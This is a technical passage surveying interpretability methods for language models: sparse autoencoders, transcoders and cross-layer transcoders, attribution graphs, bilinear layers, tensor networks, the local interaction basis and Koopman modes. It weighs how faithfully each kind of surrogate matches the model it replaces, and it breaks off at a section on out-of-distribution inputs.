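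Even so, only 44–68% of all features recurred between runs, whether or not the researchers removed the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the features span largely the same subspaces from run to run, and that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Two SAEs may therefore place an activation in the same plane but use different features to span that plane. Before relying on a single feature, researchers can check whether it recurs in SAEs trained from other random starts. Gemma Scope 2 includes such SAEs for some layers and settings.

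## Replacing computation with transcoders

A transcoder replaces part of a model's computation instead of just describing its activations. This makes it much easier to trace how one feature leads to another, but researchers are then tracing the transcoder's steps, and the original model may reach the same activations through different steps.

### One transcoder per layer

MLPs are hard to trace through. An SAE feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the input. To get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imitated MLPs with wider, sparser ones. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and L1 penalty as the original SAE design, but it reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. With TC(x) for that prediction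 and zᵢ for the activation of feature i, training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The only nonlinearity is now in the features themselves. If an early feature i has activation zᵢ and writes in the direction dᵢ, and a later feature j reads along eⱼ, then i's direct contribution to j at the same token is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product is the same for every text and only zᵢ changes, so researchers can list the features that would activate feature j without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a feature in GPT-2 without reading any of the text that activated it. They traced its connections back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons between citations. They were right, as they saw when they read the text that activated it most strongly.

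### Features that write to several layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same information often passes through a long chain of similar features. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer research model with "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge such a chain into one feature, which reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xₗ for the residual stream at layer l and yₗ for the output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

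aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} aₖ

Eₗ is the encoder for layer l, and D_{k→l} is the decoder from the features of layer k to the MLP output of layer l. Researchers train all the layers together, minimizing

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the vector made by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features.

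On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But in the per-layer version, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds reinforced each other. The CLT version does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction occurs in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

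### Running the whole surrogate

In the full replacement model, the CLT replaces every MLP, while attention works as before. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from ordinary pretraining text, but kept only those where the original model's top prediction was correct and had a probability below 80%. This filter removed the easy tokens that almost any surrogate would get right and every token that the original got wrong, so the 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement model of a much smaller network, on prompts written for that study.

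Errors also compound, because the CLT learns from the original model's activations, but each layer of the replacement model receives activations that earlier approximations have already altered. If each of 17 replaced layers independently had a 96% chance of preserving the answer, together they would preserve it about half the time. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image models stayed close to their original performance when only late layers were replaced, but got worse when every layer was replaced for every part of the image.

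Reconstruction is still far from complete on larger models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted CLTs to Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK*. A standard JumpReLU version left 32% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features per token. Their version, which uses a fixed total of 360 features per token, divided among the 36 layers as needed, left 27% unexplained.

### A match by construction

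To study a single prompt, researchers correct the surrogate's errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record the error term yₗ − ŷₗ at each layer and token, and add it back to the CLT's output as a constant, as they can with an SAE. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. This produces the local replacement model, whose activations and outputs all match the original's on that prompt.

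Any surrogate would achieve this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. If every feature in the CLT were dead, ŷₗ would be zero and the error term would supply the whole MLP output. Random features would match just as well. Similarly, a program that does nothing can reproduce merge sort's answer on one list if someone records the difference between the program's output and the sorted list, then adds it back.

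The local replacement model also matches the original model only on the prompt it was built for, because its error terms are specific to that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to change something and check whether the two models still agree.

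### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} adds up all the linear routes from s to t. Since everything except the features is linear, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't explain where their contents came from. On one disguised request for malware, they covered almost the whole prompt.

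For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. Some estimate the sum, and another works out its last digit. The last-digit path uses features that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These features promote sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to one. With A for the resulting matrix, the matrix

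B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of each node on every other node through paths of any length. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. That 20% is a share of influence inside the graph, so it doesn't measure how well the remaining features would reproduce the original's answer. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

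The graph also leaves out inactive features, which can be important. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Haiku that familiar names suppress. When Haiku invents an answer, it does so partly because these features stayed off, but they don't appear in the graph unless a researcher adds them.

Researchers score graphs by how much influence passes through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the stricter of two such measures. On one prompt, a CLT scored 0.61 on it and per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. However, a surrogate could also improve this score by reconstructing activations well through the wrong steps.

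### Perturbing both models

An attribution graph suggests how the original model works, and researchers test this by intervening on that model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit it would get by adding 9 to 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

These tests were lenient. Researchers usually changed groups of features together. To get a clear effect, they often pushed activations to negative values instead of zero, and they chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Some of the predicted effects were almost guaranteed. Suppose feature A excites B, which excites C. With attention frozen, suppressing A must reduce the input to B, because the fixed vectors that define the two features determine that effect. Only the later effect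 on C tests whether the graph matches how the original model works.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features affect which later ones.

They then made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 between the two models. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. A graph is therefore more reliable for the next few layers than for a long chain of steps.

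A larger dictionary reconstructed activations better, but its responses to perturbations were slightly less faithful in direction and much less faithful in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model freezes normalization, which would otherwise rescale the activations after a perturbation.

### A feature for one data point

The details of Olah's absolute-value example show how a transcoder can acquire a mechanism that the original lacks. The original turns each input number into its absolute value:

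yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most entries are zero and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder fitted to this data learns almost exactly the two ReLU features per entry that the original uses.

Olah then made one data point recur, such as in 5% of the examples:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

With a penalty on active features, one feature that recognizes p and writes out the whole answer is cheaper than three general ones:

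contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For instance, let λ = 1 and b = 2. On p itself, p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. The three ordinary features must then stay off, or the answer would be too large. The feature for the first entry could do this by computing

ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃)

This is still correct when x₁ is positive and the other two entries are zero, and is zero on p. If the other two features change in the same way, the transcoder is also correct on p. But on (1, 1, 0, …) it returns (0.4, 0.4, 0, …) instead of (1, 1, 0, …). Such inputs are rare in sparse data, so the error has little effect on the training loss.

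The memorizing feature grows stronger with the product of how often p recurs and how heavily training penalizes active features. The feature would be justified if the original model had also memorized p. Language models also train on text with many repeated passages, so a transcoder feature for a famous sentence could come from the model's own memorization or from the fitting procedure.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

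The two mechanisms agree on p but respond differently to small changes. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, the original changes only y₁. The memorizing feature raises y₁, y₂ and y₃ by the same amount, because it responds to their sum. The Jacobian J is the matrix of all these slopes, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. For the first three entries, the two Jacobians at p are

| | Original | Transcoder with the memorizing feature |
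|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore tried adding the difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating full Jacobians would take too much compute in a large model. Instead, training can draw random directions v and penalize ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², whose average equals the squared difference between the full Jacobians up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature but left the features for the first three entries slightly distorted.

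A transcoder could satisfy this penalty without becoming faithful. It could learn features that barely activate but have steep slopes, by giving them large weights and very negative biases. These features would correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty.

A perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose the original spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, the Jacobian has one strong direction and perhaps nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would reproduce interference that researchers want to leave out. Also, slopes that match at the training points may not match far from them.

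### A skipped step

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in another way, because they don't have to compute a result at the layer where the original does. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this with a small network that they wired by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

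e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when the first XOR is true, and g + h is 1 when the second one is. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer gives e = 1 and g = 1, and the second gives i = 1. If d changes to 1, g falls to 0 and so does i.

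Lange and colleagues fitted a CLT with 32 features per layer to all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly, but it replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. None of its second-layer features activated. Instead, four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Another four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the values that didn't apply.

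A graph built from this cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would connect the inputs directly to the answer, but removing the link between the original network's two layers breaks the calculation. The CLT was correct on every possible input, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the difference. Per-layer transcoders fitted to the same network kept the second step, and their second-layer features took input only from e, f, g and h.

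### Why extra decoders are nearly free

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A CLT with a TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so an active feature can write to any number of later layers without counting more than once toward that limit. Computing the answer in the second layer would require another active feature.

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the decoders only through the length of the joined vector dᵢ. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers. The joined vector has length √N, while the vectors of N separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of N. For nine layers, these lengths are 3 and 9.

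The tanh makes this reduction in penalty larger. With c = 1, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, and one that writes to two layers has a penalty of tanh(√2) = 0.89. The second decoder therefore adds only 0.13, compared with 0.76 for a separate feature. The same reduction lets a CLT merge seven Copenhagen features into one. The loss has no term that distinguishes a feature that persists through several layers from one that skips a calculation.

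Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would be about N times the penalty for writing to one. They also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. They had not tested either change systematically. One researcher who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

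### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in real models, their early layers should do too much of the computation. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

They also built attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B from existing transcoders. In the CLT graphs, features in the first two layers made almost all of the contribution to the top output, whereas with per-layer transcoders, contributions built up steadily through the network.

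The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, so memory and general grammar both contribute. The CLT graph leads almost directly from the input tokens to "sell", as if the model had only memorized the text.

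The verb features seem to be real. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on the text of an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

This is evidence that the CLT missed something, but it doesn't establish how Gemma completes the licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this passage and the per-layer transcoders could be showing structure that Gemma doesn't have. The transcoders for Gemma also came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. A lookup table works for 16 inputs, but for most of what a language model does, the table may be far too large.

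Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that features do not always concentrate in early layers. Their CLT for Qwen3-8B had most features in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, with a peak of 14.4 per token in layer 16. Some early layers still had more than their difficulty would suggest, including layer 3 with 13.8, and the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early surplus to how easily early features can write to later layers. Their method improves reconstruction but does not remove this incentive to use early layers. It may even strengthen the incentive, because it ranks features by the total length of what they write to all layers.

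### Other replacements for the MLP

Anthropic researchers have also tried a different kind of surrogate. A transcoder splits a calculation into many narrow features, such as the one for sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, although the original may use one general rule for many such sums. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, therefore replaced features with small matrices that switch on when needed:

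f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

The first factor determines whether transform t is active, and UₜVₜ is the linear operation it applies. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but a transform's output direction depends on x, so one transform can handle many related cases.

In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures had lower error at a given sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also much closer to the original's than the transcoders' were. This is partly because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while a single transform in Haiku could cover up to 512.

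But this comparison counts one transform as equal to one feature, even though a transform contains far more to understand. Researchers could interpret when transforms switched on about as easily as they could for features, but they found it harder to interpret what the transforms did. In some graphs, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

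The original neurons may be a better starting point than researchers had assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with that of the MLP it replaced. Features that closely copied individual neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, scoring about 0.3 on their own, while the other features scored about 0.05.

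Another replacement model used only the most active neurons in each layer, followed by a trained linear map. It reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the concern about shortcuts, but they call the evidence preliminary, and a feature can be real without matching a single neuron. Their Jacobian tests cover only very small changes. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but across their full range they were noticeably harder. Transcoders also picked out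 specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented cleanly.

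## Diagonalizing and truncating a model's computation

Transcoders only approximate an MLP, but some computations are simple enough to diagonalize, which means rewriting them exactly in coordinates where their parts no longer interact. The change of coordinates loses nothing. Losses come from forcing a nonlinear model into a diagonalizable form and from discarding small components afterwards.

### A worked example

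Suppose a model's output depends on products of pairs of inputs. A symmetric matrix Q can hold the coefficients, and the output is then a quadratic form:

xᵀQx = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

Take three inputs and the output

2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + 0.1x₃²

The effect of x₁ depends on x₂, so nobody can explain one without the other. But let a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, b = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and c = x₃. The same output is now

3a² + b² + 0.1c²

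This is a sum of three separate contributions. The new axes are the eigenvectors of Q, and 3, 1 and 0.1 are its eigenvalues. Every symmetric matrix has such axes at right angles to each other.

To simplify further, a researcher might drop the term with the smallest coefficient and keep 3a² + b². At (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 1), this gives 4 instead of 4.1, an error of about 2%. At (1, 1, 10), it gives 4 instead of 14. The error is 0.1c², so for an input of length r it can't exceed 0.1r². This bound is useful only if the inputs have limited length, and large errors won't show up on a test set where c stays small. Low-rank approximations of attention may have the same problem outside the training distribution.

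Keeping the largest eigenvalues gives the closest match to the matrix Q, but not always the closest match to the outputs on real data. If c were usually around 10 while a and b stayed around 1, the term with the smallest eigenvalue would contribute the most to the output.

### Bilinear MLPs

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry after passing one list through a nonlinear function σ. With W, V and P for the weight matrices and ⊙ for entrywise multiplication, a gated MLP computes

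P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]

A bilinear MLP leaves out σ. Each hidden entry is then a product of two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), which is a quadratic form in x. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to interpret a layer from its weights alone. They choose an output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and add up the hidden entries' quadratic forms in proportion to their effect on it. The result is a single matrix Q, with

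output in that direction = xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

where vᵢ are the eigenvectors and λᵢ the eigenvalues. An attribution graph is exact for one prompt, but this formula is exact for every input to the layer.

In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, two of the top eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top and another two the lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

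Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a reverse-engineering challenge. A classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. A single eigenvector computed this similarity, since squaring makes a pattern and its negative count equally. But the method doesn't work on the architecture used in the challenge, so the eigenvector shows how a bilinear model solves the task, not how the challenge's network did.

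Using bilinear layers seems to reduce a model's capability only slightly. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers reached the same loss as ordinary ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. They also cite 2020 tests by Noam Shazeer in which bilinear layers did better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than the gated layers that are now common.

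The formula covers one layer and one output direction at a time, and in a language model researchers have to choose the directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The algebra is still exact there, but the autoencoders' features only approximate the model's activations.

### Several layers at once

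Stacking bilinear layers raises the degree of the polynomial. One layer gives products of two inputs, two layers give products of up to four, and three give up to eight. There are too many coefficients to list, but they have a compact structure because each layer's weights are compact. Physicists and mathematicians call such structures tensor networks.

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents image classifiers of this kind, called χ-nets, and an algorithm that simplifies all their layers together. Starting from the input, the algorithm rewrites each layer so that its directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and moves whatever is left over into the next layer. For each connection between layers, it then finds the directions that matter most to the network as a whole. Neither step changes the outputs. The algorithm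 then deletes the weakest directions.

The table shows the accuracy of χ-nets and ordinary ReLU networks on photographs of house numbers.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

The abstract describes the accuracy as "equal", but with three layers the χ-net makes about 15% more mistakes. Truncation reduced accuracy less than the choice of architecture did. In the three-layer model, Dooms and colleagues could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

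Analysing each layer separately suggested that the connections between layers used between 83 and 229 effective dimensions. Analysing the layers together reduced this to between 2 and 13. The joint analysis also showed that the first two layers mostly multiply their inputs by a constant, so they do little more than add up patterns. The last layer contains most of the real interactions. These are essential, since a purely linear model gets only 23% of the images right.

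Dooms and colleagues prove a bound on the truncation error. With L layers, χ for the full network's table of coefficients and χ′ for the truncated one,

‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖

holds if the truncation at each connection discards no more than a share ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of a measure of its total strength. For three layers and ε = 0.1, that share is about 0.07%. But the bound applies to the coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work. The gap between the two can be large, because doubling an input multiplies a product of eight inputs by 256. A tiny discarded coefficient can therefore matter a great deal on an unusually large input.

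They also expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because interactions may then span many layers.

### A new basis for an existing network

The local interaction basis is meant to give similar benefits without constraining the model, by changing only the coordinates used to describe an existing network's activations.

In a linear network, each layer is a matrix W. Its singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, splits W into a rotation, a rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation. In rotated coordinates that leave only the rescaling, each feature affects exactly one feature in the next layer. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that the local interaction basis gives such coordinates in linear networks of any depth.

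For real networks, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, work backwards from the output. At each layer they:

1. find the principal components of the activations, which are the directions at right angles along which the activations vary most;
2. drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to vary equally;
3. measure how strongly each remaining direction affects the features of the next layer, using slopes collected over many inputs;
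4. rotate to the directions that best separate these effects, and drop any that have no effect.

In a nonlinear network, the slopes change with the input, so each input would need its own rotation. The method instead uses one compromise rotation for all inputs. Its developers have not proved that this rotation gives the sparsest possible interactions.

The method worked well on a small image classifier. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points when only 25 connections remained between each pair of layers. In each layer, one direction also captured nearly all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several directions. Setting the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the network uses this direction.

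On GPT-2 Small, the new basis was hardly better than principal components. With either, Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80–95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1 nats, about a 10% increase in perplexity. If a layer has 768 features on each side, even the remaining 5% is about 29,000 connections. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most others had no clear meaning. One was most active on "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that didn't explain its weaker activations.

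Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition. Apollo Research, where they did the work, confirms in its summary *All Science Papers* that the derivation did not assume superposition. Arora and colleagues later found sparse circuits in the MLP neurons of ordinary models, so a change of basis may not be needed everywhere.

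### When many matrices can share one basis

Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier has a different matrix Q for each digit, and so different eigenvectors. A single basis for all ten digits would be simpler, but it is possible only under a strict condition, which also limits which recurrent models people can simplify in this way.

A recurrent model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps its memory in a state vector h. In many recent designs, the update is

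hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

where uₜ comes from the current input and the matrix Aₜ determines what happens to the old memory. Aₜ can change with every token. If one fixed basis makes every Aₜ diagonal, each coordinate of the memory fades or rotates independently of the others.

Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, applies a classical theorem to these models. Such a basis exists exactly when each transition matrix is diagonalizable and every pair commutes, meaning that

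AA′ = A′A

Matrices must commute to be diagonalized in the same basis. Diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so their order doesn't matter, and changing the basis doesn't alter that.

DeltaNet, a recurrent model that can erase selected memories, breaks this condition. In its simplest form, it erases whatever the state holds in the direction of a key k of length 1:

A = I − kkᵀ

With two coordinates, let A erase the direction (0, 1), and let A′ erase the direction (1, −1)/√2:

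A(x, y) = (x, 0)

A′(x, y) = ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2)

Applying A′ and then A to the state (0, 1) gives (½, 0), but applying A and then A′ gives (0, 0). Because the order matters, no single basis diagonalizes both matrices, although each is diagonalizable by itself.

The criterion therefore excludes DeltaNet and the related models DeltaProduct and RWKV-7, except in degenerate settings. All three versions of Mamba qualify, as do many other recurrent models, such as RetNet and gated linear attention. Some of these aren't written in diagonal form, but a fixed change of basis makes them diagonal.

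An excluded model can still have a diagonal version with the same outputs if the basis is allowed to change as the model reads the text. When every transition is invertible, the product of all transitions so far can serve as the basis, and the memory then changes only when the model writes to it. But the rules for writing to and reading from memory may now depend on all the text so far, so the complexity has moved from the transitions to these rules, where it is no easier to understand.

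Rochau's language-model experiments compare new designs with Mamba models, which all meet the criterion, so the experiments don't measure how much capability developers would give up by requiring it. A reader also can't learn from a shared basis what any coordinate of the memory means.

### Modes of a fitted linear surrogate

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat an ordinary transformer as a recurrence in which each layer is a step in time. They were looking for components that don't depend on the method used to find them, unlike sparse autoencoder features, which vary with the random initialization.

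They choose a list of functions of the residual stream, Ψ(x), including some nonlinear ones, and fit a linear rule for how the list changes from one layer to the next:

Ψ(next x) ≈ AΨ(x) + Bu

The method treats u, the output of attention, as an external input. The eigenvectors of A are called Koopman modes, after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. If u is zero and Ψ(x) lies along a mode with eigenvalue 0.9, the next layer shrinks Ψ(x) by a tenth.

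If the rule holds exactly, the eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates used for Ψ, and researchers can identify them from data. Dhor and Chen prove that with M samples, the error in the eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as much data should halve it. They checked this by comparing the eigenvalues from two halves of the data. Quadrupling the data roughly halved the largest difference on Qwen3-8B, but reduced it by only about a third on GPT-2 Small.

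In practice the linear rule is only approximate, so forcing the model into linear form loses fidelity even before any modes are discarded. With 32 functions, the error in predicting the next layer's values was 30% of their overall size for GPT-2 Small, 18% for Gemma 2 2B and 15% for Qwen3-8B.

### Why the modes differ from the main directions of variation

People often summarize activations by their principal components. Dhor and Chen prove that these usually can't be the Koopman modes, so the directions that stand out in the data usually aren't the ones that researchers can reliably identify.

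A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. If A isn't normal, at least one principal component isn't a mode. Principal components are always at right angles, so if they were all modes, A would have a full set of eigenvectors at right angles and would be normal. The proof assumes that A's eigenvalues are distinct and smaller than 1 in size, and that the outside input u behaves like random noise.

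A small example shows how far apart the two can be:

A = [0.9, s; 0, 0.5]

The semicolon separates the rows. One mode points along (1, 0) and the other along (s, −0.4). When s is 0.4, they are 45 degrees apart. As s grows, the modes become nearly parallel, while the principal components stay at right angles to each other. When s is about 100, the weaker principal component is 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode.

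The condition number of the eigenvectors measures this. It is 1 when the modes, scaled to equal length, are at right angles, and it grows as they get closer to parallel. It was 78.7 for GPT-2 Small, 38.2 for Gemma 2 2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B. In two dimensions, even the lowest of these values would put the modes only about 3 degrees apart.

These numbers show that the two sets of directions differ in all three surrogates, but they don't measure how much, because one nearly parallel pair is enough to make the condition number large. Unlike the eigenvalues, the condition number also depends on how researchers scale and mix the functions in Ψ, so it describes a particular fitted surrogate as much as the original model.

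### Modes against principal components

The theorem doesn't predict which directions are more useful. Dhor and Chen compared them on a task where GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. They removed a few directions at layer 9 and measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits disappeared.

| Directions removed | Principal components | Koopman modes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% |

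Removing random directions never closed more than 7% of the gap, so the modes carry information that matters to the behaviour, but principal components carried more of it. The comparison isn't a direct test of the theorem, since it used principal components of the raw activations and the model's real attention outputs. Translating the modes back into the residual stream also introduced a typical error of 23%, which may have worsened their results.

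The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the fit on different samples of text, the spaces spanned by the 16 modes that seemed to matter most for the task had an agreement of only 0.29, where 1 means identical. Researchers can estimate the full list of eigenvalues fairly reliably and still disagree about which modes make up a circuit.

Principal components had a smaller lead over the modes when the task was to predict activations further ahead. On a scale where 0 is the best possible set of directions and 1 is a random set, the lead fell from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead. The modes did not do better at any distance tested.

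Dhor and Chen also trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with a penalty that pushed the features to follow a linear rule between layers. This made the eigenvalues 41% more consistent between data samples. But the unexplained variance rose from 22.2% to 25.5%, and the average similarity between features from different random starts fell from 0.526 to 0.428.

For anyone who wants to keep only r components of the linear surrogate, there is a standard bound on the truncation error:

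error ≤ 2(σᵣ₊₁ + σᵣ₊₂ + …)

Each σ combines how strongly inputs can excite a component with how strongly that component affects the output. These components come from a separate calculation and are generally not the Koopman modes. The usual version of the bound allows for any input up to a given size. Dhor and Chen tighten it by weighting inputs by how much they vary in real text. The attention outputs in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, but their total variance was only 10.8 times the variance along their strongest direction, so the tighter bound could be ten or more times smaller.

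This helps only for inputs that resemble the text used to measure the variance. In the worked example, it would mean assuming that c is rarely as large as 10. The bound also requires all eigenvalues to have magnitude below 1, which the fitted ones may not. It compares the truncated surrogate with the full surrogate, so any truncation error adds to the 15–30% by which the full surrogate already misses the original model's next layer.

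## Surrogates on inputs unlike those they were fitted to

A truncated surrogate can match its original closely until an input is large in a direction the surrogate discarded, as with c = 10 in the worked example. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike those used to fit or test a model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether simplified transformers still match their originals on such inputs.

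### Matching brackets

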